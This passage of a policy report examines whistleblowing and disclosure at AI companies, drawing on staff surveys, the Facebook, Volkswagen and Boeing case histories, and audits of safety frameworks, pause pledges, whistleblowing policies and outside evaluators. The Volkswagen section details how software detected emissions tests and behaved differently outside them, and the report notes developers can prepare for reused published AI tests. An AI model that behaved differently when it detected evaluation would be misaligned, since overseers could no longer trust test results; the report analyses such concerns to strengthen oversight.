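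Witnesses who stay silent cite fear of retaliation about as often as the expectation that nothing will change. In the Institute of Business Ethics survey, 34 percent of employees gave each reason. In Gallup's survey, 22 percent of those who stayed silent expected no action and 20 percent feared retaliation. Ganz and Koch call the expectation of inaction "the primary deterrent to whistleblowing", a stronger claim than these figures support.

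### Asking AI staff

No published survey appears to show whether AI company staff know their employer's reporting policy, trust it or would use it. AIWI has worked with Coventry University to develop an anonymous online survey of staff at frontier AI companies. The university's ethics board approved the survey, but AIWI does not seem to have published any results or the number of responses. The survey relies on volunteers, so it may attract people with a grievance and miss those who are most afraid of their employer.

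In companies' answers collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to a published policy, while xAI and Anthropic said they had unpublished ones. These answers cannot show whether employees have read their company's policy or believe it.

The next best evidence is AIWI's collection of cases, which covers six named AI insiders and 16 anonymous cases. Almost three quarters are therefore anonymous, compared with 13 percent in Beri and Baker's sample. Beri and Baker started from lists of notable people, whereas AIWI also counted unnamed sources in news stories, so the difference doesn't show that AI staff are more secretive than other whistleblowers. AIWI found that in most of its cases insiders raised the concern internally first, and usually went outside after that had failed. That fits the British pattern, but the collection, like the court papers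 on fraud, probably misses most insiders whose companies listened.

Some companies have made this kind of research harder. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after a campaign asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblower channels. The technology news site The Information reported that other companies were supportive.

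### Would better protection change the answers?

Only whistleblowers know why they spoke up, whom they told first and what they feared, so researchers have to ask them. But their answers cannot show whether a new protection would lead more people to report, because they leave out those who stayed silent. At least 43 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied feared retaliation but reported anyway. If 43 percent of their silent colleagues were also afraid, fear probably made little difference, but if 90 percent were, it may have silenced many of them. Beri and Baker recorded what they could find about such colleagues but considered the information too sparse and imprecise to publish.

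Employees report unethical behaviour much less often than they say they would, so asking them what they would do is an unreliable guide to what they will do. Wetherell and Pendell, in *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*, cite a 2020 Gallup survey in which nine in ten employees said they would report unethical behaviour if they saw it. Only about four in ten of those who see it report it.

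A better survey would ask AI staff whether they had seen a safety problem in the past year, whom they told, in what order, and what happened next. Repeating it every year could provide some evidence about the effects of a new law. It is too late to collect baseline data for SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, but not for the proposed federal act, which would protect contractors, whom California's laws leave out. If AIWI or a university began surveying employees and contractors now, it could later check whether reporting rose more among contractors than among employees after the act passed.

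## Case histories from social media, cars and aircraft

The histories of Facebook's ranking formula, Volkswagen's emissions software and the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software are well enough documented to show how a software decision can stay hidden for years while dozens of people know about it. Surveys can count the employees who stay silent, but they can't explain how this happens. In all three cases, employees objected inside the company long before the public heard of the decision.

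### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would encourage people to interact more with friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, explain how the company scored "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction such as a heart or an angry face was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30. Facebook adjusted the points according to whether people were friends, strangers or members of the same group, and arranged the feed to encourage as much of this interaction as possible.

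This scale did not distinguish a kind comment from an insult. That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed list mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from readers arguing about race. If Facebook counted all of them as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes.

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being, but the company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Metz reported for CNN Business that the company drew up the new metric quickly that December. The change worked fairly well commercially. People spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day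 mostly improved.

In the summer of 2018, within months of the new formula's introduction, many users told Facebook's researchers that their feeds had got worse. A Polish political party estimated that the formula had led it to increase the negative share of its posts from half to 80 percent. Data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. According to Nieman Lab (2021), one staff member had warned that favouring emoji reactions could also promote spam and clickbait.

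Some of this evidence is weak, since parties and publishers had reason to blame the algorithm for their own behaviour. Facebook's experiments are more convincing. The formula boosted posts that people were likely to comment on or share after others had reshared them. When engineers reduced this boost for civic and health information, false content spread less.

Facebook adopted that fix for civic and health posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it to other subjects. After briefing Zuckerberg, she told colleagues that he was open to a test but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a loss of the interactions the formula counted. The researchers' warning had reached the one person who could certainly act on it, and he had weighed it against engagement.

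In 2021 Frances Haugen, who had worked on civic integrity at Facebook, filed complaints with the SEC and gave the *Wall Street Journal* internal research, memos and other documents, most of them written by her colleagues. The newspaper began publishing its articles in September, and she testified before a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021) quotes her charge that Facebook "has repeatedly misled the public" about what its research had found. Accusing the company of misleading the public was a shrewd way to frame a complaint to the SEC, which does not regulate how platforms rank posts.

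Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is probably true, but the company's data scientists had claimed only that the formula rewarded angry posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to answering that claim when he said that people will find ways to exploit any such formula, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

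The best-documented changes to the formula came before the leak. By September 2020 Facebook had cut emoji reactions to between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents. In August 2021 it announced wider tests of ranking political posts with less weight on how likely users were to comment on or share them. So internal research could change the product, but slowly and only in part. After the first articles appeared, Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram, but that decision was unrelated to the points for comments.

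Haugen's effect on the law is hard to isolate. She testified before committees in both houses of Congress, but Congress passed no law on how platforms rank posts in the next two years. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their ranking systems and pay for independent audits. The European Commission had proposed that law in December 2020, before Haugen went public, so at most she strengthened the case for it.

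### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

American regulators used to check a diesel car's exhaust mainly in a laboratory. The car's wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a published speed profile. The main city test lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. Manufacturers knew the profile in advance, so they could write software to detect it.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by reverse-engineering the software in its engine computers. When the engine started at ordinary temperatures and air pressure, the software treated the drive as a possible test. It then compared the distance travelled with pairs of curves showing the least and most a car could have covered at each moment of a known test. A car stuck in traffic, for example, would soon fall below the lower curve. Later versions had seven pairs. Once the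 car's distance had fallen outside every pair, the software switched to road settings that weakened the pollution controls.

The part of the code that detected tests had a German label meaning "customer-specific acoustic condition", which made it look like a control for engine noise. Bosch, the supplier, wrote the code, and carmakers filled in the values. Contag and colleagues relied partly on confidential Bosch documents that car-tuning enthusiasts had traded online to build a program that searched for the defeat device. It flagged 406 of the 926 software versions they examined.

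Many people at Volkswagen knew that its diesel software was designed to cheat American emissions tests. In the statement of facts in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, the company admitted that its managers had realised they could not build a diesel engine that both met the American emissions limits for 2007 and attracted enough buyers. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the software, which came from Audi, existed only to beat the test and that the American project absolutely could not use it. That autumn junior engineers, with their supervisors' support, took their objections to the head of engine development, who approved the software and told the meeting, in effect, not to get caught.

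In 2012 parts began failing in cars on the road, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode too long. They explained this to two senior managers, who both told them to destroy the document they had brought. The engineers then made the device more accurate by having it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, which doesn't happen during a test on rollers. Some employees objected again, but a senior manager again approved it.

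Carrier Management (2016) cites a German newspaper's report that Volkswagen's own inquiry had found the software to be an "open secret" in the engine department. According to Green Car Reports, an insider had alerted a senior manager in another department in 2011, and the manager apparently did nothing. These press accounts of an unpublished inquiry are weaker evidence than the plea agreement, but they fit it well.

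### Why nobody at Volkswagen told a regulator

Volkswagen had an internal reporting channel. According to its annual report for 2015, employees could take suspicions to two outside lawyers in confidence and, since 2014, could also use a secure electronic mailbox. The lawyers passed on 79 reports in 2015. An audit firm had also reviewed the group's internal auditors between the third quarter of 2014 and the first quarter of 2015, and confirmed that every unit it examined, including those at Volkswagen and Audi, fully met the professional standard. In October 2014, during that review, Volkswagen employees were giving California's air regulator false explanations for the emissions from the company's cars.

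There is no public evidence that anyone used the lawyers or the mailbox to report the software. One plausible reason is that many who understood the software had helped build it and would have been reporting themselves. According to NDTV (2016), Volkswagen promised not to dismiss employees who came forward by 30 November 2015, but it made that offer only after the scandal broke. German law was little help because the country had no general whistleblower statute until 2023. Engineers had also seen managers overrule three sets of objections, so they would have had little reason to expect a fourth to succeed. Nobody has tested these explanations against one another.

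### A $69,000 road test

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned the tests that exposed the software because it wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. It expected to find good examples in the United States, where emissions limits were stricter. It paid a team at West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three cars, according to slides the team later presented (Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*).

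For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them around California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had easily passed tests in the state's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on every route except a hilly one, so emission controls could evidently work on the road.

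The road tests revealed the gap but not its cause. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and limited their conclusions to the three cars. California's regulator kept asking more specific questions, ran more tests, and joined its federal counterpart in threatening to refuse approval for the 2016 models. In December 2014 Volkswagen offered a software update as a fix. John German of the International Council on Clean Transportation told the International Business Times that regulators later found the device still in the updated software. German found this so hard to understand that he inferred only a small part of the company had known. The plea agreement suggests otherwise, because it describes senior managers deciding to hide the device while appearing to cooperate.

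In August 2015 Volkswagen managers approved a script for a meeting with the California regulator, but an employee at the meeting disobeyed instructions and explained that some cars treated their exhaust differently in the laboratory and on the road. This was the closest the case came to an insider report, and it happened 15 months after the university's final report. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating two weeks later. Around the same time about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

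Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, and prosecutors charged six of its executives and employees (U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). The university team suggested that regulators measure emissions on the road and use surprise test cycles. The European Union made road tests part of the approval process for new car models from 2017.

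### The Boeing 737 MAX and its single sensor

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the nose seemed too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

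MCAS estimated the position of the nose from the angle at which the aircraft met the air. The aircraft had two sensors measuring this angle, one on each side, but MCAS acted on a reading from only one. To take an invented failure rate, if each sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000, software that relies on one sensor will go wrong equally often. Software that shuts itself off when the two sensors disagree will go wrong only if both fail in the same way at once, which would happen on one flight in 10 billion if the failures were independent. Real failures may share a cause, so the improvement could be smaller, but it would not have required another sensor.

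In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off the MCAS software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain reported other warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not learn how the earlier flight had been saved. In March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

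### What Boeing's staff knew

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. The report found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not give the test result to its customers or the FAA, and no rule required it to. It also did not tell airline pilots that MCAS existed.

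The FAA relied heavily on Boeing employees to find such problems. It authorised some of them to check designs on its behalf while Boeing still paid their salaries. This system, known as delegated certification, in effect replaced an external channel for raising concerns with an internal one. In 2016 one of these employees raised concerns inside Boeing about what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data, the two problems at the centre of both crashes. His colleagues dismissed the concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and he did not pass them on to the FAA.

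An internal Boeing email from June 2013 records a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid closer scrutiny by the FAA and extra training for pilots. A representative authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and expensive training would have made the MAX harder to sell.

The FAA also had trouble handling internal warnings. Its managers sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft staff survey from 2020, 49 percent of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 percent gave fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report them.

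Most of this came out only after the second crash, when the committee collected roughly 600,000 pages of documents, many of them from Boeing and the FAA, and formally interviewed about two dozen people. Whistleblowers also gave the committee information. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States until November 2020, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors. A month later Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and extends whistleblower protection to their employees. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

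Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate. A Boeing engineer who wanted in 2016 to report the reliance on one sensor might therefore have struggled to name a rule that it broke, a difficulty many AI engineers face now.

### The three cases compared

| | Facebook | Volkswagen | Boeing |
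|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden choice | Comments worth up to 30 times as much as likes | Pollution controls that weakened outside tests | Flight software that relied on one sensor |
| Who knew | Data scientists, engineers, the chief executive | Engineers and successive heads of engine development | Engineers, a test pilot, some employees acting for the FAA |
| Record | Memos, research reports, training videos | Emails, presentations, the code itself | Emails, engineering documents, a simulator result |
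| Route that exposed it | A former employee went to the SEC, the press and Congress | Outside road tests, then regulators' questions | Crash investigations, then Congress's demands for records |
| Who could interpret it | Any careful reader, though only Facebook could test the effects | Emissions engineers, and later software analysts | Flight-control engineers and test pilots |
| Time hidden | Over three and a half years from the ranking change | Nearly nine years from the first approval, over two from the road tests | More than five years from the 2013 email to the first crash |
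| What followed | Hearings, but no federal ranking law in the next two years | $4.3 billion in penalties, six people charged | A 20-month grounding, a new certification law, a $2.5 billion settlement |

Employees at all three companies spoke up, but their warnings stopped at different levels. At Boeing, the 2016 concerns apparently stayed among colleagues. At Volkswagen, the objections reached successive heads of engine development, and the plea agreement does not describe anyone taking them to the management board. A confidential line to directors or a regulator might have helped at both companies. It would have done much less at Facebook, especially if reports ended with the chief executive, who already knew of the problem and preferred to protect engagement.

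Of the five steps from knowledge to action, documentation seems to have made the most difference. The files let Haugen quote Facebook's own data scientists; without them, she would have been a former product manager giving an opinion that the company disputed. Congressional investigators found the simulator result in Boeing's records, not in an interview. Testimony mattered at Volkswagen, where an employee's spoken admission ended the deception, but the regulators he spoke to already had measurements that fitted his account and none of the company's other explanations.

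These cases are a poor basis for estimating rates or drawing general rules. Like the well-known whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, they are famous because the facts eventually came out, so they leave out dangerous designs that a company quietly fixed or that nobody has discovered. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators searched Boeing's records knowing what had caused the crashes, while a manager in 2016 may have seen the same concern among hundreds of others, most of which came to nothing. The cases also don't prove that outside testing works better than whistleblowing, since only Volkswagen's exposure began with an outside test.

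Outsiders were unusually well placed to test Volkswagen's cars. Anyone could obtain one, the law set a numerical limit on emissions, and instruments could measure those emissions directly. By contrast, outsiders could not obtain Facebook's ranking formula, and they had no reason to simulate a failure of software that Boeing had not mentioned to pilots.

AI models fall in between. Outside evaluators can buy access to a finished model and try to make it help with a dangerous task, much as the university team drove a Passat into the hills. A developer can prepare for published questions that are reused, so the team's proposal for surprise tests would suit AI too. But no test of the finished model would show that managers had cut a promised four-week safety check to one week. An outsider could learn that only from the company's records or from someone who had seen them.

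## Audits of what AI companies promised and disclosed

Researchers without a company's records or a source inside it can still compare what the company promised with what it has published. Several groups now score AI companies this way. One score may measure how much a company has promised and another how much evidence it has given of keeping those promises, so a company can do well on one and badly on the other.

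### Eight promises and thirty questions

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models in search of flaws, to share information about risks, to mark AI-generated images and to protect their models from theft. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept their promises.

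In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from public documents whether 16 companies had kept their commitments. The commitments don't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase quoted from the text. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company and supported each answer with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76 percent) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The study counted only what a company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports.

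The companies earned 256 of the 480 possible points, an average of 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent). Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13 percent), though it had joined only five months before the cut-off.

The commitment on model weights shows how the scoring works. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The scoring for this commitment used three questions drawn from its text.

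| Question | Anthropic | Amazon | Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company keep its weights in a secure environment? | Yes: it described two-party controls and other protections | Yes: it described how its cloud service protects weights | No evidence found |
| Does it have a programme to detect insider threats? | Yes: its safety framework mentions one | No evidence found for its main models | No evidence found |
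| Does it limit access to people whose jobs require it? | No: it described tools for managing access, but not specifically for weights | No evidence found | No evidence found |
| Score | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The companies scored lower on this commitment than on any of the other seven. The study's summary gives the average as 17 percent, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. Palantir accounts for the difference, because the text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero while the detailed table gives it full marks.

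A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't show that a company broke its promise or, in Anthropic's case, that any employee could copy the weights. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of a company's security could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that for each of the three questions at least one company published adequate evidence, so the others could probably say more without much danger. Outsiders still can't assume that silence about security is bad news, the way Grossman's and Milgrom's customers do when a test score is missing.

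Some of the points also mean little. Eight companies received full credit for marking AI-generated images and audio because they made no models that produce them. Without those points, the overall average would be 50 percent. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models.

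The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Membership itself helped companies earn two of the 30 points, but that explains at most 7 of the 33 percentage points between the groups. The members may have kept more of their promises, or they may just publish more about their models. The scores also do not measure whether any company changed its conduct because of the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a promise, companies report what they have done about it, including what they would not have done otherwise.

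They based their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 questions about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The index gives credit for disclosure whether or not a company promised it, so a low score on it is not evidence of a broken promise either.

### How much the safety frameworks promise

Each developer writes its own safety framework, unlike the White House commitments, which were the same for every company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They gave partial credit, with less for "we may" than for "we will".

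Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent. The scores measure how much the frameworks commit companies to, compared with a standard that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, not how many promises the companies kept. It is more useful to compare the scores with what rivals already promise. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks would score 54 percent, three times the median. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

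On individual criteria, seven of the 12 companies scored zero for having internal auditors check how they manage AI risk. All 12 scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. At the time of the scoring, a company could therefore suppress outside evaluators' findings without breaking its framework.

Broken promises to publish are the easiest to prove, since discovering them doesn't require an insider. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues list six that had not done so, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). They also report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its test results, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing such results.

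### From "will" to "may"

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, so the researchers could compare the wording.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Commits to having outside teams test its safeguards | Says it may show outside teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | Commits to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency | Says it may notify law enforcement |
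| Google DeepMind | Sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example | Refers to a substantial acceleration from historical rates |
| Google DeepMind | Names three councils involved in governance | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Does not let competitors' risks justify a release | Allows it to justify a release by how little risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose |

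A draft of xAI's framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published that August, omitted the thresholds. The timing looks suspicious, and xAI gave no clear justification for the change, but this does not prove that it dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 had crossed them.

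These revisions resemble the move from "four weeks" to "appropriate testing" in the theoretical example, where stronger whistleblower protection made a precise promise too risky. SB 53 can't fully explain them, though, because xAI made its changes more than four months before the act took effect. Companies may have been preparing for the act, or they may have found their earlier promises inconvenient for ordinary commercial reasons. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that a company may weaken its public wording while its internal practice stays the same or improves.

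### The promise to pause

The most important promise that companies weakened was to pause if their models became dangerous faster than they could make them safe. Several safety frameworks had included this commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned such pledges.

The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the index, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 headings such as external testing and whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then gave each company a US-style letter grade, without fixed weights for the headings. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

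The grades depend on the graders' views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself that release their models' weights and let customers add whatever safety controls they need. That is a reasonable objection to some of the tests, but releasing weights doesn't prevent a company from publishing the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

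The finding about pauses depends less on the panel's opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks. In version 3 of its framework, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It now promises to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. According to the panel, Google DeepMind has in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has backed away from its own.

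Anthropic explained its change at length, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this favourably with the unexplained revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind. The usual argument for making a pause conditional on competitors pausing too is that a careful developer that stops alone loses customers and influence while less careful ones carry on, so the world may be no safer. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But these offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. Nobody has specified what would start such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

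The argument has some force, but the new condition makes the promise almost impossible to break. Suppose three developers each promise to pause if the other two do, and all three discover that their models are dangerous. Each can continue without breaking its promise because the others have not paused.

The change also makes it harder for insiders to report a breach. Under an unconditional pledge, an employee who saw a dangerous test result and knew that training was continuing could have reported a breach, and SB 53 could have protected her report to the state. To identify a breach of a conditional pledge, she would also need to know what was happening inside rival companies. One reviewer on the institute's panel concluded that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". An honest retraction is still better than a promise the company secretly intends to break,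 because outsiders at least know not to rely on the promise.

### Comparing whistleblowing policies

In 2025 AIWI began a campaign to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and later to publish figures on how well those policies work. At the time, OpenAI was the only one of six leading companies that had published its policy. By June 2026 Anthropic had published one too, covering breaches of its safety framework. Its broader policy on violations of law and company rules is still internal.

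The Future of Life Institute, with AIWI's support, assessed whistleblowing under three headings: how much of the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. To judge the quality of each policy, its staff scored it from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, most of which came from international standards and the EU directive. They also sent companies 16 questions about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta answered at least some of them, while Google DeepMind said that nothing had changed since the previous year.

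| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy public | Yes, for breaches of the safety framework | Yes | No | No | No |
| Range of people protected | 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Independence of whoever receives reports | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Separate route for complaints about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
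| Protection for going to the press | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover for breaches of AI safety commitments | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Measurement of how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all points | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral averaged 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero throughout. As in the White House study, a zero can mean the institute found no information. Google's 5.6 warrants even more caution because it is based largely on the company's own description of a policy that outsiders cannot read.

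In the survey, Anthropic and Meta said their policies protect former employees, contractors, research partners and suppliers with access to company systems. OpenAI's answer left out former employees. This is a serious gap, since people often feel free to speak only after they have left.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all said that the people who handle reports can open an investigation without management's approval, even into senior managers, and can bring in outside experts. At OpenAI, the board, the legal and compliance department and human resources each have a role. Meta is developing a separate procedure for breaches of its safety framework, under which every report would ultimately reach an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An engineer's report about a shortened safety test would therefore go to the Chief AI Officer even if that officer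 had approved shortening it.

The institute could not verify the answers, and a company's answer can overstate the protection in its policy. OpenAI ticked the option for "full" protection of people who report outside the company when internal channels fail, and the question listed accredited journalists as possible recipients of such reports. But OpenAI's accompanying note mentioned only government agencies that enforce the law, and the institute gave the company 5 out of 10 for protecting disclosures to the press.

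Scores for the same company also differ widely between studies. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75 percent for encouraging staff to speak up, because the company promises in its safety framework to protect whistleblowers who warn the government of imminent threats to public safety. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI's whistleblowing policy 1 out of 10, because the company had disclosed very little about how reporting works. OpenAI got only 25 percent from Stelling and colleagues but did fairly well with the Institute, mainly because Stelling and colleagues considered its safety framework but not its separate whistleblowing policy.

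None of the nine companies publishes how many reports it receives, how long investigations take or how many employees suffer retaliation. The institute points out that Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. But nothing in Volkswagen's count for 2015 pointed to the emissions software. For such figures to be useful, companies would also have to disclose what the reports were about and how they responded.

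A company can have a decent policy and still treat people badly. Meta's average of 4.7 is not far below the leaders', but the company obtained an emergency arbitration order that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her critical memoir and exposes her to a $50,000 penalty for each breach. OpenAI told the institute that its agreements contain non-disparagement clauses only where the employee and the company have both agreed not to criticise each other. Of the 12 companies in the framework study, only Anthropic promised in its framework not to use such clauses in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

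### Auditors by New Year's Eve

All of these scorecards rely on what companies choose to publish. An agreement signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 could bring in people who can see more than that. The six companies that signed were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding.

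The accord had no deadlines until officials met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). A company that misses the date faces no penalty. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have also scheduled board reviews for January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

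This is an improvement on the commitments of 2023 because journalists can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards on the controls they might examine. Unless those standards cover test results as well as procedures, the audits may achieve as little as the chemical industry's audits did under Responsible Care.

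Auditors usually report to the client who pays them, so the public may learn only that an audit took place unless the standards or the contracts require publication. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, requires independent audits, though the institute's panel warns that such audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

### Evaluators inside the building

Developers already invite outsiders to test models before release, but usually for a short time and on the developer's terms. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that several government and independent groups had tested its GPT-5.5 model. It also disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely before outside testing finished. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity and partly because it had begun a longer project with OpenAI.

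In the autumn of 2026, two companies announced arrangements that let outside evaluators work with them on an ongoing basis. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and likened them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. Anthropic's other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

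OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms address the gap that Stelling and colleagues found in every framework, since neither company can simply suppress an unwelcome report. How much the public learns will depend on the redactions. A developer has good reason to remove instructions for making a weapon, but it could also, without good reason, remove the sentence "the company tested for one week instead of four" by calling its testing schedule confidential. As a simple safeguard, every report could state how much the company removed and on what grounds, so that readers could at least see when a company was hiding a great deal.

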